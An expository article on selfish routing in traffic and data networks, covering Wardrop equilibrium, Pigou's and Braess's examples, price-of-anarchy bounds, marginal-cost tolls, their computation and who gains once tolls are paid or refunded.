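# Tolls, incentives and central managers in network routing

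## What goes wrong when everyone takes their own fastest route?

Network routing is the choice of paths for traffic through a network, such as cars on city streets or packets of data on the internet. Links slow down as they fill, so each user's travel time depends on the others' choices. When all users take their own fastest route, total delay is usually higher than it needs to be. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, transport researchers put it into mathematical form in the 1950s, and around 2000 computer scientists began to calculate how large the extra delay can get. The two main remedies are tolls, which a road authority or network operator charges on crowded links to change users' choices, and central management, in which a manager chooses the routes for some or all of the traffic.

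Uncoordinated routing is usually called selfish routing. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) assume that users try to minimize their own travel time and have no wish to harm anyone. A user can be a driver, a data sender or a routing program. They credit Friedman with observing that data networks reach the same outcome when a protocol computes shortest routes using latency as its measure of distance.

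### Flows, equilibrium and optimum

A network consists of nodes, such as junctions or routers, and of links that join them. A route is a chain of links from an origin to a destination. A flow is the amount of traffic on each route and link: write fₚ for the traffic on route p and fₑ for the traffic on link e, which is the sum of fₚ over all routes that pass through e. Each link has a latency function ℓₑ, the rule that gives the travel time on the link for each amount of traffic on it. The standard model requires this function to be continuous, never negative and never decreasing. The latency of a route is the sum over its links:

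ℓₚ(f) = Σ ℓₑ(fₑ)

Total latency is the travel times of all users added up. One can add them route by route or link by link, with the same result:

C(f) = Σ ℓₚ(f) · fₚ = Σ ℓₑ(fₑ) · fₑ

Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) proposed two criteria for how a fixed amount of traffic might divide among alternative routes. Under the first, all routes in use take equally long, and no unused route would be faster for a single vehicle. This is the user equilibrium, in which no user can do better by switching route alone. In symbols, ℓₚ(f) ≤ ℓᵣ(f) for every route p that carries traffic and every other route r between the same two points. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. Since the number of journeys is fixed, this flow, called the system optimum, also has the lowest C(f).

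Wardrop thought the first criterion was likely in practice, because drivers would keep switching routes until none of them could gain by it. He called the second the most efficient because it minimises vehicle-hours. In his numerical example with three routes, the difference between the two was small.

*Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), a graduate textbook, bases the equilibrium on two assumptions, that every driver wants the least travel time and that every driver knows the travel times on the links. If one of two routes in use were faster, some drivers would switch to it and slow it down until the times were equal. The textbook defends both assumptions for commuters, who make the same trip daily, but not for summer traffic around a national park. Even commuters may not react to a difference of a minute, and after a closed road reopens, some drivers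 stay on the routes they found in the meantime. The basic model is also static, so it treats congestion as steady over the whole period under study, such as a morning peak.

Within those limits, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in the 1950s that an equilibrium always exists, and that if a network has several, each link has the same latency in all of them. Their method, retraced in Roughgarden's (2007) survey *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, was to show that equilibrium flows are exactly the flows that minimise the sum, over all links, of the area under the link's latency function between zero and fₑ. Total latency instead sums the area of the whole rectangle, fₑ · ℓₑ(fₑ), so an equilibrium need not minimise it.

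### Pigou's two roads

Pigou's example is the smallest one that shows the loss. Two roads lead from the same origin to the same destination. The wide road takes 1 unit of time however many people use it. The narrow road takes x units of time when it carries x units of traffic. One unit of traffic, made up of a very large number of users, has to make the trip. The unit of traffic might be a thousand cars and the unit of time an hour.

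The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, since x is at most 1, and it is strictly faster as long as anyone is on the wide road. At equilibrium everyone therefore takes the narrow road, everyone travels for 1 unit of time, and total latency is 1. Now let x be the traffic on the narrow road and choose it so as to minimise the total:

C = x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

Total latency C is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the users then take the narrow road and arrive in half the time, while the other half take the wide road and still need 1 unit. Selfish users in this network instead minimise the sum x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1. Total latency at that equilibrium is 4/3 of its lowest possible value.

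If a share d of the traffic moves from the equilibrium to the wide road, the people who move lose nothing, since both roads take 1 unit at equilibrium, and each of the 1 − d who stay gains d. The total saving is d(1 − d), which is largest at d = 1/2, where it equals a quarter. None of the saving goes to those who move, and once they have moved, each of them could save time by going back, which would delay those who stayed. Economists call a cost that one person's decision imposes on others an externality. The classical way to make users take it into account is a marginal-cost toll, equal to the extra delay that one more user causes to the others on a link.

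### Braess's paradox

In Pigou's network, the optimum helps half the users and leaves the rest where they were. In a 1968 example from the German mathematician Dietrich Braess, selfish routing makes every user worse off than the optimum would. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) describe a simplified version, which they trace to Schulman, in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?*

One unit of traffic travels from s to t through either v or w. The links from s to v and from w to t have latency x, where x is the traffic on that link. The links from v to t and from s to w have latency 1. Each route has one link of each kind, so the traffic splits evenly and everyone has a latency of 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. This split also minimizes the total latency.

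Then someone builds a link from v to w with latency 0. The first user to try the route s–v–w–t needs only 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1, a saving of a third. The link from s to v never takes longer than 1, so going to w through v is never slower than going there directly. Likewise, going from v to t through w is never slower than taking the direct link. In the new equilibrium all traffic takes s–v–w–t, so both congestible links carry the full unit and everyone's travel time rises from 3/2 to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Nobody gains by switching, because each of the old routes now also takes 1 + 1 = 2. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that no use of the new link lowers total latency, so the best possible flow has not changed.

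Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated the original version from the German in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. Its network has the same shape, with latency 10x on the two congestible links, 50 + x on the two slower ones and 10 + x on the connecting link, and the effect of the connecting link depends on the amount of traffic. With 6 units of traffic, the link raises everyone's travel time from 83 to 92. With 2 units, all the traffic uses the link, and travel time falls from 61 to 52. With 20 units, nobody uses it, since the old routes take 160 and the route across would take 210. The paradox occurs only in a middle range of demand, so a planner who tested the new road on a quiet day would find that it reduced travel times.

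The effect also occurs outside traffic. Cohen and Horowitz built a mechanical equivalent, in which a weight hangs from two springs joined by a taut string, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise.

### How bad it can get

Such cases can be compared by their price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio, and Papadimitriou named it. For routing, it is the total latency at the worst user equilibrium divided by the total latency at the system optimum, so it equals 1 when selfish routing does no harm. It is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 in Pigou's network and 2 ÷ 3/2 = 4/3 in Braess's network with the extra link.

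The agreement is no accident. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network whose latency functions are linear, meaning of the form ax + b with a and b not negative. The bound holds for any number of roads, any layout, and any number of origins and destinations, at any level of demand. Later authors found a much shorter proof, which Boyles and colleagues include in their textbook. Let f be the equilibrium flow and g the optimal flow, and freeze all travel times at their equilibrium values. Every user is already on a fastest route, so moving the traffic over to g at these frozen times cannot reduce the sum:

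Σ ℓₑ(fₑ) · fₑ ≤ Σ ℓₑ(fₑ) · gₑ

The right-hand side differs from the true total latency of g by (ℓₑ(fₑ) − ℓₑ(gₑ)) · gₑ on each link. For a linear latency function this is a(fₑ − gₑ)gₑ. Since fₑ − gₑ and gₑ add up to fₑ, their product is largest when they are equal, so the difference is at most a·fₑ²/4, which is at most a quarter of ℓₑ(fₑ) · fₑ. Adding up over the links gives C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f)/4, or C(f) ≤ 4/3 · C(g). No linear network can therefore be worse than Pigou's two roads, which meet each of these inequalities exactly.

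Steeper latency functions remove that protection. If the narrow road's latency is x raised to the power p instead of x, everyone still takes it at equilibrium, because users consider only the delay and not how steeply it rises with traffic. Total latency is still 1. As p grows, the optimum sends a smaller minority over the wide road but saves more by doing so, because on a steep curve a little less traffic means much less delay.

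| Latency of the narrow road | Traffic on the narrow road at the optimum | Total latency at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| x² | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| x⁴ | 0.67 | 0.47 | 2.15 |
| x¹⁰ | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3.51 |

These ratios are the worst that any network can produce with polynomial latency functions of that degree and no negative coefficients. They grow without limit as the degree p rises, roughly as p divided by its logarithm. Roughgarden concludes more generally that, for any class of latency functions that includes the constants, a network of two nodes and two links, like Pigou's, can come arbitrarily close to the worst case. The worst case therefore depends on how steeply delay rises with traffic, not on the size or complexity of the network.

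Data networks can fall at the steep end of this range. A common model of a router queue has latency 1/(u − x), where u is the link's capacity and x is its traffic, which goes to infinity as the link fills. If the total traffic R stays below the smallest link capacity in the network, u_min, the worst price of anarchy is (1 + √(u_min/(u_min − R)))/2. That is about 1.2 when total traffic is at most half of the smallest capacity, and 5.5 when it may reach 99 percent.

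Roughgarden and Tardos proved that, for all latency functions, selfish routing never has a higher total latency than the best possible routing of twice as much traffic through the same network. Because this guarantee compares two different amounts of traffic, the price of anarchy at today's demand can still be huge.

The bounds also apply to Braess's paradox. With one origin, one destination and linear latency functions, closing links can never cut travel time by more than a factor of 4/3. With steeper functions, closing a single link can halve it, and closing several links in a network of n nodes can cut it by a factor of about n/2. For linear latency functions, leaving the network as it is keeps travel time within a factor of 4/3 of the best that closing links could achieve. Roughgarden showed that no efficient algorithm for choosing which links to close can guarantee a smaller factor unless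 P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### The latency function that planners use

Transport planners mostly work with a curve that goes back to the US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR), whose *Traffic Assignment Manual* appeared in 1964. For a road with free-flow time t₀ (the travel time when it is empty) and capacity c, the BPR function is

ℓ(x) = t₀ · (1 + 0.15 · (x/c)⁴)

Compared with an empty road, a trip takes about 1 percent longer when traffic is at half of capacity and 15 percent longer at capacity. At twice the capacity, it takes 3.4 times as long. The constants 0.15 and 4 are conventional. *Intermodal Network of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Micromobility Systems* (2025) describes the formula as widely used among planners and researchers, and *Time-Critical Multimodal Medical Transportation* (2026) adopts the same two values as standard practice to estimate driving times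 in Ohio. Researchers also refit the curve to local measurements. *Urban Arterial Speed–Flow Equations for Travel Demand Models* plots the standard curve alongside a refitted one and field data from arterial roads.

The function is a polynomial of degree 4, so the bound of 2.15 applies. Ordinary cases fall well below this bound, because the worst case requires a road that takes almost no time when empty, so that nearly all its travel time comes from congestion. Boyles and colleagues work through an example with 7,000 travellers in an hour. One road takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 4,400 vehicles an hour; the other takes 10 minutes and has a capacity of 2,200. At equilibrium, 3,376 travellers take the slower road and 3,624 take the faster one, and both trips last 21.0 minutes.

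Minimising total latency on the same two roads puts about 4,130 travellers on the slower road, where the trip takes 22.3 minutes, and about 2,870 on the faster road, where it takes 14.3. The average falls to 19.1 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 1.10. Unlike in Pigou's network, the optimum makes more than half of the travellers worse off than at equilibrium, by a little over a minute each. Estimates for whole cities need data on real networks and are left to the discussion of central control.

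### Small users and large ones

All of this assumes that each user is too small for one person's switch of route to change any travel time. Game theorists call such a model nonatomic. It treats traffic as a fluid that can divide in any proportion, so a link may carry 12.5 vehicles. Boyles and colleagues allow fractions largely because problems with whole vehicles are very hard to solve, even on small networks. They add that the fractions hardly matter on a road with hundreds or thousands of vehicles an hour.

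The assumption that no single user affects congestion is harder to justify when one party controls a noticeable share of the traffic, as a large delivery fleet or a major data sender may. In an atomic model, each user is large enough to affect congestion alone. Suppose two users with half a unit of traffic each share Pigou's network, and neither can split its traffic. If both take the narrow road, each has a latency of 1, and neither gains by moving to the wide road. If they take different roads, the user on the wide road has a latency of 1 and would still have a latency of 1 after switching. Both outcomes are equilibria, but their total latencies are 1 and 3/4. Because equilibria can differ in this way, the price of anarchy is defined using the worst one.

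If the two users can split their traffic and each minimises the total travel time of its own half, each sends 1/3 of a unit over the narrow road and 1/6 over the wide one. Total latency is then 7/9, close to the optimum, because a large user bears part of the delay it causes. A single user with all the traffic would bear all of the delay and so would choose the optimum unprompted. But if users cannot split their traffic, the worst price of anarchy over all networks with linear latency functions rises from 4/3 to 2.5, and to about 2.62 if the users differ in size. From here on, the model is nonatomic unless noted.

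## Why does charging for the delay one causes lead to the best routing?

A toll on the narrow road in Pigou's network can make half of the users willing to take the wide one, because the narrow road's delay and toll together then equal the wide road's delay. The idea goes back to a paragraph in Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), which he wrote to settle a different question. No one proved that the idea works on a whole network until 1956.

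### From Pigou's carts to a theorem

Pigou imagined carts travelling from A to D by one of two roads, B and C. Without intervention, the traffic divides so that driving is equally troublesome on both. Moving a few carts from B to C might make the trip much easier for those left on B and only slightly harder for those on C. Pigou wrote that in that case "a rightly chosen measure of differential taxation against road B" would improve matters. The passage has no numbers and no formula for the tax. Button (2020), in *The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application*, describes it as only a few lines long, yet it occupied leading economists for decades.

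McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, argues that Pigou used roads to illustrate a claim about industries with diminishing returns, such as wheat growing, rather than to solve traffic congestion. Pigou claimed that competition makes these industries produce too much even when no producer harms another. The claim was wrong, and the example did not fit it, since a cart on a crowded road does harm the other carts. Pigou's own examples of such harms included London's smoke but not its traffic.

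Frank Knight, a founder of the Chicago School of economics, replied in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924). He changed the carts to trucks and made one road wide but badly surfaced and the other good but narrow, as they have remained in later versions of the example. He objected that the tax would be unnecessary if the better road had a private owner, because the most profitable charge is also the one that limits traffic to the socially best amount.

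In Pigou's network, if x users take the narrow road, each saves 1 − x compared with the wide one, so the owner can charge each of them 1 − x and earns x(1 − x). Revenue is highest at x = 1/2, with a toll of 1/2. This revenue equals the total time saved compared with sending everyone over the wide road. *Private Access Fees and Congestion* (Salant and Seegert, 2015) points out that an owner who maximises revenue therefore minimises total latency without meaning to.

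Knight's result requires a free road that never congests and that some drivers still use. Salant and Seegert also let two owners compete when both roads congest. To attract one more driver, an owner then has to cut the toll further, because the rival road speeds up as drivers leave it. Both owners therefore charge more than the delay that a driver causes on their own road. Suppose the second road takes 1 + y units of time with y units of traffic. The optimum puts 3/4 of the traffic on the first road, with marginal-cost tolls of 3/4 and 1/4. The competing owners charge 4/3 and 2/3, which puts only 2/3 of the traffic on the first road. Total latency is 0.889, compared with 0.875 at the optimum and 1 without tolls, so the owners' tolls remove most of the excess latency.

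Pigou dropped the example from later editions, which Salant and Seegert consider far too hasty. McDonald suggests that it came back because a widely used collection reprinted Knight's article in 1952. Two years later the transport economist A. A. Walters used the two roads to argue for a daytime licence to drive in central London, almost fifty years before the city introduced a similar charge. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten also started from the two roads in their 1956 book, then moved on to networks with any number of origins, destinations and routes. They concluded that efficient use of such a network requires a toll on every congested link. Roughgarden credits Pigou with suggesting such tolls and these three with making the idea rigorous.

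### The toll, step by step

A link with x units of traffic contributes x · ℓ(x) to total latency. A little more traffic raises this contribution at the rate

d/dx [x · ℓ(x)] = ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x)

where ℓ′(x) is the slope of the latency function, the extra travel time per extra unit of traffic. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time, which the newcomer already takes into account. The second is the delay to everyone else: each of the x units already on the link loses ℓ′(x). The marginal-cost toll is this second term:

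τ = x · ℓ′(x)

The toll is measured in units of time, so a road authority has to convert it into money. If all drivers value an hour at $20, a toll of 6 minutes is $2.

Tolls are high when latency rises steeply with traffic. On a road that follows the BPR function, the toll is four times the delay that congestion adds to the trip, because the function raises traffic to the fourth power. A driver who loses 3 minutes to congestion adds a total of 12 minutes to other drivers' trips. For a router queue with latency 1/(u − x), filled to 90 percent of capacity, the total delay to others is nine times the sender's own latency.

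To see why these tolls produce the optimum, let f be a system optimum and move a small amount of traffic from a route p to another route r between the same two points. Total latency rises by the marginal costs ℓ + x · ℓ′ of the links on r and falls by those of the links on p. Since f is already optimal, the move cannot lower the total, so the marginal costs along p add up to no more than those along r. If τₚ stands for the sum of the tolls along route p, this means

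ℓₚ(f) + τₚ ≤ ℓᵣ(f) + τᵣ

for every route p that carries traffic and every alternative r. Apart from the tolls, this is the condition for a user equilibrium. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium of the tolled network, and no user can lower the sum of travel time and toll by switching.

If the tolls stay fixed at their optimal values, the tolled network has no second, worse equilibrium. A fixed toll adds a constant to a link's latency function, so each link has the same latency in all equilibria, as in any other network. Two equilibria can then differ only in the traffic on links where latency is flat, and the toll on those links is zero because the slope is zero. Users therefore pay the same total tolls in both equilibria. The sum of their latency and tolls is also the same, so total latency is too.

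In Pigou's network, the narrow road has slope 1 and carries 1/2 at the optimum, so its toll is 1/2. The wide road has slope 0 and needs no toll. With half the users on each, the narrow road costs 1/2 in time plus 1/2 in toll, and the wide road costs 1 in time. Nobody gains by switching, and total latency is 3/4. In Braess's network with the connecting link, the same formula gives a toll of 1/2 on each of the two congestible links and nothing elsewhere. When the traffic splits evenly between the two old routes, the costs are:

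| Route | Travel time | Tolls | User cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s–v–t | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| s–w–t | 3/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| s–v–w–t | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The route across is still the fastest, but the two tolls cancel its advantage. The even split is the only equilibrium, since any traffic on the route across would raise the latency of the congestible links. Everyone's travel time falls from 2 back to 3/2, though users may not be better off after paying the tolls.

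Other tolls can produce the same flow. Cole and colleagues show that a toll of 1/2 on the connecting link alone also restores the even split in Braess's network. As long as everyone has to travel, only the differences in toll between routes matter. On the two BPR roads with 7,000 travellers, the formula gives tolls of about 9 minutes on the slower road and 17 on the faster one. A toll of 8 minutes on the faster road alone works just as well, because it equals the difference between the trip times of 14.3 and 22.3 minutes. *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints* (Harks, Kleinert and colleagues, 2015) cites work that uses linear equations and inequalities to describe all the tolls supporting a given optimum. A planner can search this set for the tolls that collect the least money or apply to the fewest links.

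### Fixed tolls and tolls that follow the traffic

The toll on the narrow road can be a constant 1/2, or it can vary with the traffic and equal x. The two tolls are equal at the optimum but differ when conditions change. Suppose roadworks raise the travel time on the wide road from 1 to 3/2. The optimum now puts 3/4 of the traffic on the narrow road. With the varying toll, travel time plus toll on the narrow road is x + x, which reaches 3/2 at exactly x = 3/4. With the constant toll, the sum is x + 1/2, so everyone takes the narrow road and total latency is 1 instead of 15/16.

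To set a fixed toll, a road authority must know the optimal flow on the link, which depends on the latency functions of the whole network and on how many people travel between each pair of places. (In Pigou's network the constant toll suits any amount of traffic, because the travel time on the wide road does not depend on how many people use it.) To set a toll that varies with the traffic, the authority needs only the latency function of that one link and a count of the traffic on it, which is why it did not need to know about the roadworks on the other road.

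Tolls of the second kind change the shape of the latency functions. For example, a linear function ax + b becomes 2ax + b. Equilibrium flows minimise the sum of the areas under the latency functions. With these tolls, the area under each function ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x) is x · ℓ(x), the total latency on that edge, so selfish users who pay them minimise total latency across the network. For this to hold in every equilibrium, marginal cost must never fall as traffic grows, which is true of the linear, BPR and queueing functions used so far.

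Some real tolls vary with traffic, but they do not necessarily use this formula. Harks and colleagues describe a fast lane near Tel Aviv where the toll varies to guarantee a speed of 70 kilometres an hour. An operator can apply such a rule with a speed sensor and without knowing the latency function, but the rule does not in general minimize total latency.

### Computing the optimum for a large network

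A city's road network has too many routes to list, but planners can still compute its optimum if marginal cost never falls as traffic grows, because the problem is then convex. Convexity means that if no small change to a flow lowers total latency, no large change does either, so a computer can improve a flow bit by bit without getting stuck short of the optimum. A program that computes equilibria can also compute the optimum if a planner replaces each latency function ℓ(x) with the marginal cost ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x).

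A classic procedure is the Frank-Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956, the same year as the book by Beckmann and colleagues. It starts from any flow and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the marginal cost of every link at the current flow.
2. Treat these costs as fixed, and find the flow that sends all traffic along the cheapest routes.
3. Move part of the way from the current flow to this new one, stopping where total latency is lowest.

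In Pigou's network one round is enough. With everyone on the narrow road, the marginal costs are 2 on the narrow road and 1 on the wide one, so step 2 moves everyone to the wide road. Step 3 then mixes the two flows to minimize total latency, which is 1 − x + x² and is lowest at x = 1/2. Both marginal costs are now 1, so another round can't reduce total latency.

Large networks need many rounds, but step 2 remains easy because computers can find shortest routes quickly without listing all the alternatives. Each round also gives a lower bound on the best possible total latency, so the planner knows how far the current flow can be from the optimum. The method slows down near the optimum, and newer algorithms reach high precision sooner. Once the planner knows the flow, they can calculate the toll on each link as x · ℓ′(x).

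### Users who may stay at home

So far everyone has had to travel. If people can stay at home, minimising total latency no longer makes sense as a goal, because it is zero when nobody travels. The natural replacement is to maximise welfare, the total value of the trips made minus the total latency. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten already covered this case, which economists call elastic demand. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) gives a small example with a single road whose latency is x. There is one unit of potential users, whose values for the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1 unit of time.

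Without a toll, people travel if the trip is worth more to them than the time it takes. Half of them travel, because the road then takes 1/2 and the last person to join values the trip at 1/2. Welfare is 1/8. But another traveller adds 2x to total latency, x in their own travel time and x in delay to others. If the x people with the highest valuations travel, the next one values the trip at 1 − x, so another trip is worthwhile only if 1 − x is at least 2x. The optimum is x = 1/3, where welfare is 1/6, a third higher than without a toll. A toll of x, equal to the delay a traveller causes others, achieves this. At x = 1/3, the travel time and the toll are each 1/3, so exactly the people who value the trip at 2/3 or more travel.

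The earlier proof covers this case if staying at home counts as one more route, on which people lose the value of the trip instead of time. The level of the tolls now matters as well as the differences in tolls between routes, because a toll on every route keeps some people at home. But a private owner of this road has no free road to compete with and earns most by charging 1/2. Then only a quarter of the users travel, which is too few, although welfare is still higher than without a toll.

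Su and colleagues extend the result to users who choose between several destinations and value each differently. In their example, 9 units of users value each of two destinations at between 0 and 3, and the roads there have latencies of 6x + 33 and 4x. Without tolls, only half a unit goes to the first destination, and total latency is 307. The optimum sends 2 units there and lowers total latency to 286. Tolls of 12 on the first road and 28 on the second support this flow. Everyone who switches also ends up at the destination they value more, which they had avoided because the trip took slightly longer. Su and colleagues prove that finding the best flow is still a convex problem in this setting.

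A hard capacity limit can require a fee on top of the marginal-cost toll. Suppose the single road can take at most half a unit of traffic, and everyone values the trip at between 2 and 3. At that limit the trip costs 1/2 in time and 1/2 in marginal-cost toll, so everybody still wants to go. A further fee of 3/2 raises the cost to 5/2, and only the half with the higher valuations travel. The marginal-cost toll is too low here because the latency function covers only delay to people on the road, not the effect on those the limit shuts out.

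### What the proof assumes

Each user must be negligibly small, because a large one would pay twice for the part of the delay that it already bears.

All users must also have the same toll sensitivity, because otherwise the same toll in dollars is worth different amounts of time to different people. Cole and colleagues call this assumption classical but "obviously quite strong".

The authority must be able to put a toll on any link that needs one, which real schemes rarely allow. London and Stockholm charge only for access to the centre, and Harks and colleagues conclude that such restrictions rule out classical marginal-cost pricing.

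Setting the right toll requires accurate latency functions, and in particular accurate slopes, which are harder to observe than travel times. An authority that measures a congestion delay of 3 minutes and assumes the standard BPR power of 4 will set a toll of 12 minutes. If the true power on that road is 2, the toll should be 6 minutes.

Finally, the result requires traffic to settle. The proof identifies a flow in which no user wants to switch routes, but it does not describe how users reach that flow or how long they take to reach it after a toll or the weather changes.

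## Are users better off once they have paid?

The toll of 1/2 in Pigou's network reduces total latency by 1/4, but half of the users pay it, so the road authority collects 1/4. Each user's cost, measured as travel time plus tolls in the same unit, is still 1, so users gain only if the authority returns the money to them.

A planner who minimises total latency does not count tolls as a loss, because someone else receives the money that users pay. Cole and colleagues study what happens when users never get their tolls back. Refunds may cost too much to organise, or the charge may not be monetary. For example, an operator who deliberately slows a link to keep traffic off it collects nothing to refund.

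### What tolls can save without refunds

With linear latency functions and a single origin and destination, marginal-cost tolls never lower user cost. Cole and colleagues prove this by noting that the toll turns a latency of ax + b into a cost of 2ax + b. If only half the traffic were travelling, each link would carry x/2, and its cost with the toll would be ax + b again. Half the traffic with tolls therefore faces the same costs as all the traffic without them, and adding the other half never lowers the cost at equilibrium.

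In Pigou's network, tolls leave user cost unchanged because traffic never slows the wide road. If the wide road instead takes time 1 + y, where y is its share of the traffic, marginal-cost tolls of 3/4 on the narrow road and 1/4 on the wide road raise user cost from 1 to 3/2. A toll of 1/2 on the narrow road alone produces the same flow but still raises user cost to 5/4.

The proof also works for latency functions of the form axᵖ + b if all links have the same power p. This includes the BPR function with its usual power of 4. On the two BPR roads with 7,000 travellers, everyone's trip takes 21.0 minutes without tolls. Marginal-cost tolls on both roads raise user cost to more than 31 minutes, and the 8-minute toll on the faster road alone raises it to 22.3. Cole and colleagues know of networks in which marginal-cost tolls lower user cost, but these need latency functions shaped almost like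 steps, and they call the example contrived.

Other tolls can leave users better off than marginal-cost tolls do. In Braess's network with the connecting link, user cost is 2 both without tolls and with marginal-cost tolls. A toll of 1/2 on the connecting link alone lowers it to 3/2, because everyone then avoids that link and nobody pays.

At best, tolls replace the equilibrium with the optimum and cost users nothing, so they cannot reduce user cost by more than the price of anarchy. For linear latency functions, that limit is a factor of 4/3, which Braess's network attains. For arbitrary latency functions, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, but Cole and colleagues prove that tolls in a network of n nodes can reduce user cost by a factor of at most n/2, rounded down, so tolls in a four-node network can at most halve it.

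With two nodes the factor is 1, so tolls on parallel roads never help users who get no refund, no matter how steep the latency functions are. However the traffic shifts, at least one road in use carries at least as much traffic as before. Its users travel for at least as long as everyone did before the toll, and at equilibrium all users have the same user cost.

These limits are the same as those for closing links, which is no surprise, since a high enough toll closes a link. With linear latency functions, tolls never beat the best choice of closures in any network. With other functions they can, because a toll can thin out the traffic on a link without emptying it. The smallest case in Cole and colleagues' construction has the layout of Braess's network and 2 units of traffic:

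- The connecting link from v to w takes no time.
- The links from s to w and from v to t take 1 unit of time with up to half a unit of traffic, and 2 units of time soon after that.
- The links from s to v and from w to t take no time with up to 3/2 units of traffic, and 1 unit of time with 2 units.

Without tolls, everyone takes the route across and spends 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If the authority closes the connecting link, each of the old routes carries 1 unit of traffic and still takes 2. No other closure helps either. With a toll of 1 on the connecting link, 1 unit of traffic still goes across and half a unit takes each of the old routes. No link is then overloaded, and everyone's user cost is 1. Those who go across pay this as the toll, and the rest spend it in travel time.

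Tolls that minimise user cost are much harder to find than tolls that minimise total latency. As with closing links, no efficient algorithm for linear latency functions can guarantee a factor better than 4/3 unless P = NP, and charging nothing already achieves that factor. The proof places a network of free links in the middle of Braess's network. Tolls can lower user cost from 2 to 3/2 only if two routes cross the inner network without sharing a junction, and deciding whether such routes exist is NP-complete. For arbitrary latency functions, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) announced in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* that no efficient method could do much better than charging nothing. In their full paper two years later, they still believed that most such results hold but wrote that they had been unable to verify the details.

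### Giving the money back

If the authority divides the toll revenue equally among all users, each user in Pigou's network receives 1/4 and everyone's cost falls from 1 to 3/4. Users of the wide road travel as long as before and are 1/4 richer. Users of the narrow road save 1/2 in time, pay 1/2 in tolls and get 1/4 back. The payment must not depend on the route, because refunding the toll only to those who paid it would cancel its effect.

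Equal refunds of the toll revenue spread the benefit of tolls evenly in any network with one origin and one destination, provided that everyone has to travel and values time alike. All users then have the same user cost at equilibrium, with or without tolls, so after the refund each bears a net cost equal to the average travel time at the optimum. On the two BPR roads, the 8-minute toll raises the equivalent of 3.3 minutes per traveller. After an equal refund, everyone's net cost is 19.1 minutes instead of 21.0, including the majority whose trip now takes longer.

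When people make different trips, sharing the toll revenue equally can leave some of them worse off. On the roads with latencies x and 1 + y, a toll of 1/2 on the first road raises each user's cost from 1 to 5/4 and brings in 3/8. If only the users of these roads share the revenue, each has a net cost of 7/8. If an equal number of people who travel elsewhere also receive a share, each person gets 3/16, and the net cost for users of the two roads is 17/16, which is higher than their cost of 1 without the toll.

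The authority could still compensate users whom the tolls leave worse off. Users' total cost, counting both latency and tolls, rises by less than the revenue, and the difference is the latency saved. The revenue is therefore enough to leave nobody worse off, if necessary with contributions from groups whose costs have fallen. But the authority would have to know each group's latency before the toll and pay people according to where they travel from and to.

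When people can choose to stay at home, some can be worse off even if the toll revenue is returned. On the single road where people value the trip at between 0 and 1, the best toll is 1/3, which a third of them pay, raising 1/9. If the authority pays 1/9 to everyone, including those at home, those who still travel bear a travel cost of 1/3 plus the toll of 1/3 minus the payment of 1/9, or 5/9 in total, compared with 1/2 before the toll. Total welfare is higher, but the 39 percent of people who value the trip most are slightly worse off. Paying the money only to those who travel would cancel the toll's effect.

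Income matters too. Suppose half of the users in Pigou's network value a unit of time at $10 and the other half at $30. A toll of $10 on the narrow road sorts them by income: the richer half pay it, and the poorer half take the wide road. If the authority keeps the money, the richer users gain $5 each and the poorer ones gain nothing. With an equal refund of $5, the gains are $10 and $5. Everyone is better off, but the poorer half now spend twice as long on the road as the richer half, every day. (The next section deals with setting tolls for such a mixed population, and the section on cities with who gained in New York.)

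### Who gets the saving under other schemes

Several alternatives to a plain toll can produce the even split in Pigou's network. Total latency is 3/4 under each, but they differ in who gets the saving of 1/4. The table shows each user's cost after all payments.

| Scheme | User on the narrow road | User on the wide road | Balance of the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (everyone on the narrow road) | 1 | – | 0 |
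| Toll of 1/2, no refund | 1 | 1 | +1/4 |
| Toll of 1/2, equal refund | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 1/2 for the wide road | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Tradable credits | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Karma credits | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Optional priority for a fee of 1/2 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 |

Under karma, users take turns on the narrow road, so each of them averages 3/4 over time.

### Subsidies

An authority can pay people to take the wide road instead of charging for the narrow one. With a subsidy of 1/2, both roads cost users 1/2, and taxpayers cover the remaining 1/4. If the users are also the taxpayers and contribute equally, each again bears 3/4.

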